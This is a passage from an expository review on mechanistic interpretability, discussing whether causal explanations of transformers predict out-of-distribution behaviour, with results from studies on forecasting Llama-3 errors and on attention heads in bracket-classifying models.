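One can reasonably argue that an explanation need not predict behaviour on unseen inputs. The logic task that Pîslar and colleagues used has only 64 possible inputs, so testing an explanation on all of them leaves none unseen. It would be odd to call the explanation incomplete for that reason. Geiger and colleagues concede that, for one precisely defined behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to imagine what more we could demand than a map that gives full control over the system. They even suggest that the proof of the theorem could serve as a recipe for constructing such a map.

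They answer that researchers are almost never in this position. Researchers have seen only a sample of what the system does, they often want to know how it will behave after further training, and tasks such as "summarise this text" have no exact boundary. Even an explanation of a single answer usually implies something about how the answer would change if the prompt did, and CHIVE tests that implication. Whether an explanation must predict behaviour on new inputs therefore depends on what it claims to cover. An explanation that claims to cover only 64 inputs isn't refuted by failing on a 65th, but few claims about language models are so limited.

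An explanation of everything a model does on familiar data can also miss something already in the network. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Eighteen of the one-layer models classified familiar strings almost perfectly, but on a new kind of string they answered "true" if the first symbol was an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the negative examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar data. If so, an explanation of every answer on familiar strings could still have led to wrong predictions about the new ones.

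### Forecasting a language model's mistakes

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a mechanism helps predict when a language model will be wrong. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks: IOI, deciding whether a price lies between two bounds, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books. For each task, they took an algorithm proposed in earlier work and ran DAS on familiar prompts that the model answered correctly to find the algorithm's main variable.

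Their first method, *counterfactual simulation*, checks whether this variable can account for the model's answer to a new prompt. It copies the variable's value from the new prompt into several familiar prompts and calculates

score = (swaps that give the predicted output) / (swaps tried)

Suppose the model answers "Peru" when asked which country a city is in. The researcher takes the part of the activation that represents the country and copies it into ten prompts about other cities. If the model now answers "Peru" on nine of them, the score is 0.9, and the researcher predicts that the original answer was right. If it does so on only two, the original answer probably didn't come from the usual mechanism and is more likely to be wrong.

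The second method, *value probing*, needs no swaps once DAS has found the variable. A linear classifier learns to distinguish the variable's values, such as "first name" and "second name" in IOI, on familiar prompts. On a new prompt, the score is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely value. A probability of 0.98 suggests the model has computed the variable clearly, while 0.55 means the activation lies close to the boundary between two values. Neither method requires examples of wrong answers.

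Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities of its output tokens, and with linear probes trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. One probe used background features, which play no part in the proposed algorithm, and another used the last token of the prompt. The researchers then changed details that shouldn't affect the task, choosing changes that lowered the model's accuracy, by between 1 and 27 percentage points. Half of the answers in each test set were right, and the AUCs included:

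| Change to the prompts | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing | Probe on background features | Probe on last token | Best of four confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| IOI with Chinese names | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| City prompts in Japanese | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| City prompts with examples from one country | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
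| Exam questions with a misleading extra option | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Harry Potter, reworded question | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. Its performance also held steady when the prompts became harder. In the city task, where the prompt begins with two examples, the model's accuracy was 89% when the examples used cities in Vietnam and 72% when they used cities in Suriname. With the Suriname examples, the AUC of the best confidence score fell from 0.93 to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

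These comparisons change the method as well as the features, so they don't show that the causal role of the features makes the difference. Comparing probes of the same kind on different features is a better test. On familiar prompts, a probe on the causal variable had an average AUC of 0.90 over the five tasks, against 0.88 for a probe on the last token and 0.73 for one on background features. Over the ten changes, the averages were 0.78, 0.71 and 0.68. The causal variable's lead over the last token grew on new data, as the argument from generalisation predicts, but its lead over the background features shrank. On reworded IOI prompts, the background features did better than the causal variable, at 0.75 against 0.67.

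The near-perfect result on IOI should be interpreted cautiously. To predict what a swap should produce, the researcher needs the variable's expected value. In the paper, this value can come from either the model's answer or the new prompt. Taking it from the prompt means using the correct answer. In IOI, a simple rule gives that answer, but in practice people want such predictions when they don't know the answer.

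The forecast is also more limited than the one about the child. Counterfactual simulation needs the model's activations on the new prompt, so the model has to process that prompt first. The method then predicts whether the answer is right, rather than what the model will say about a new kind of input. It could still help catch errors in a deployed system, though each forecast requires several extra runs of the model.

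A causal role also did not guarantee that a feature would predict correctness well. Features with a higher IIA generally predicted it better, but some features in early layers had a very high IIA and predicted it poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. An explanation of an early step can therefore be accurate and still miss the later step where the error arises. Huang and colleagues propose using the forecast to choose between two candidate locations with similar IIA.

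### Forecasting a rule from attention

Li and colleagues forecast how models would label new inputs without running the models on them. They trained 270 transformers with one to three layers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore classify the training data by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. The new strings, such as `())(`, had equal numbers but bad nesting, so a model that counts would label them true and a model that checks nesting would label them false.

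All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but their accuracy on new ones varied greatly. Li and colleagues looked for signs of the nesting rule in the models' attention on familiar strings. They call a symbol a *violation* if more brackets have closed than opened by that point. In `())(`, the third symbol is a violation because one bracket has opened and two have closed. When the model was about to give its label, some attention heads consistently gave violations either more or less attention than other symbols. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it separated the two groups this way on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both.

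No one-layer model had a hierarchical head, and none learned the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings correctly under the nesting rule. But only 68% of the models that did this had a hierarchical head, so the forecast missed the rest.

Predictions for models held out of the analysis show how much the split matters. Li and colleagues first divided the models at random. They then held out all the models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay, a training setting that discourages large weights. The AUCs for predicting whether a model would follow the nesting rule were:

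| Predictor | Random split of models | Unseen training setting |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On the random split, forecasts based only on how the models were trained were more accurate than forecasts based on their attention. For an unseen setting, the training-based forecasts were close to chance, while the attention-based ones kept much of their accuracy. This is the same problem as a probe that recognises the dataset, except that here the held-out items are whole models. The general statistics, such as how concentrated the attention is, make no reference to brackets or nesting, yet they predicted behaviour as well as the hierarchical heads did. So attention on familiar strings contained information about behaviour on new ones, but the researchers' interpretation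 of the heads added no accuracy.

The second experiment used 79 models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main one to the front gives the same question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only moving the main auxiliary gives the correct question. Models with a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were more likely to use the correct rule on new ones, and 76% of them did. But the published figures imply that about 67% of all the models did, so checking for the head improves only modestly on predicting that every model will use the correct rule. This may be partly because the main auxiliary is always also the first one in the familiar sentences, so a head that looks for the first auxiliary would pass the same test.

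### When the sign isn't the cause

If hierarchical heads carried out the nesting rule, disabling them should weaken it. Li and colleagues tested this by forcing every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier symbols. They distinguished two kinds of hierarchical head: *violation-detecting* heads, which always attend more to violations, and *sign-matching* heads, which attend to violations if the last symbol is one and to the other symbols if it isn't. On new strings, the ablation weakened the nesting rule in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected, but strengthened it in models with sign-matching heads. Models with either kind tended to follow the nesting rule, but sign-matching heads seemed to work against it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

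This reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as the forecast requires, ablating either kind tended to lower accuracy on new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to attending to violations on the new ones. The result shows that a pattern can accompany a rule while working against it, but not that the heads used for the forecast generally worked against the rule.

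In the question task, disabling the heads that attended to the main auxiliary caused no reversal. The average score on new sentences changed by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. The heads were slightly useful for predicting which rule a model would follow, but the model didn't appear to need them.

A forecast can succeed in this way because the pattern and the rule have a common origin in training. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule. They compare their approach to correlational studies in genetics, which have linked red hair to a person's response to painkillers. Hair colour can help predict that response, though we wouldn't expect dyeing the hair to change it.

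This also helps reconcile the two studies. Huang and colleagues predicted which of a single model's answers were right, and causal features usually did best under shift. Li and colleagues predicted which of many models had learned a rule, so anything that tends to develop alongside the rule could improve the prediction. A correlation across 270 models is weak evidence about how any one of them works. It is also of little use for a large language model that exists in only one version, unless researchers can train enough similar models to compare.

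Li and colleagues accept this limit. They defend an *instrumentalist* view, on which a scientific description needs to predict what we observe but needn't name the real causes. A reliable warning sign may well be enough for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, but it gives less guidance on how to fix the problem. For example, a developer who strengthened the sign-matching heads to encourage the nesting rule might have weakened the rule instead.

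Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation's intermediate steps to match the network's activations, in addition to predicting its final outputs. They agree that understanding involves compressing observations into something shorter that can predict new data, as an equation does for a pendulum. But they don't accept prediction alone, because an oracle could also predict correctly and we would have no reason to trust it except its record. The requirement applies to a stated range of inputs, so an explanation can meet it on familiar data and fail elsewhere.

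Both requirements can be tested on new data. A claim that a set of heads carries out a rule predicts what the network will do on new inputs and how disabling the heads will change that. The second prediction needs its own test, because the effects of ablation on familiar data are a poor guide to its effects on new data. In the bracket models, flattening the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A researcher who tested only familiar strings could easily have concluded that the attention patterns didn't matter. Li and colleagues suggest that the models have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.
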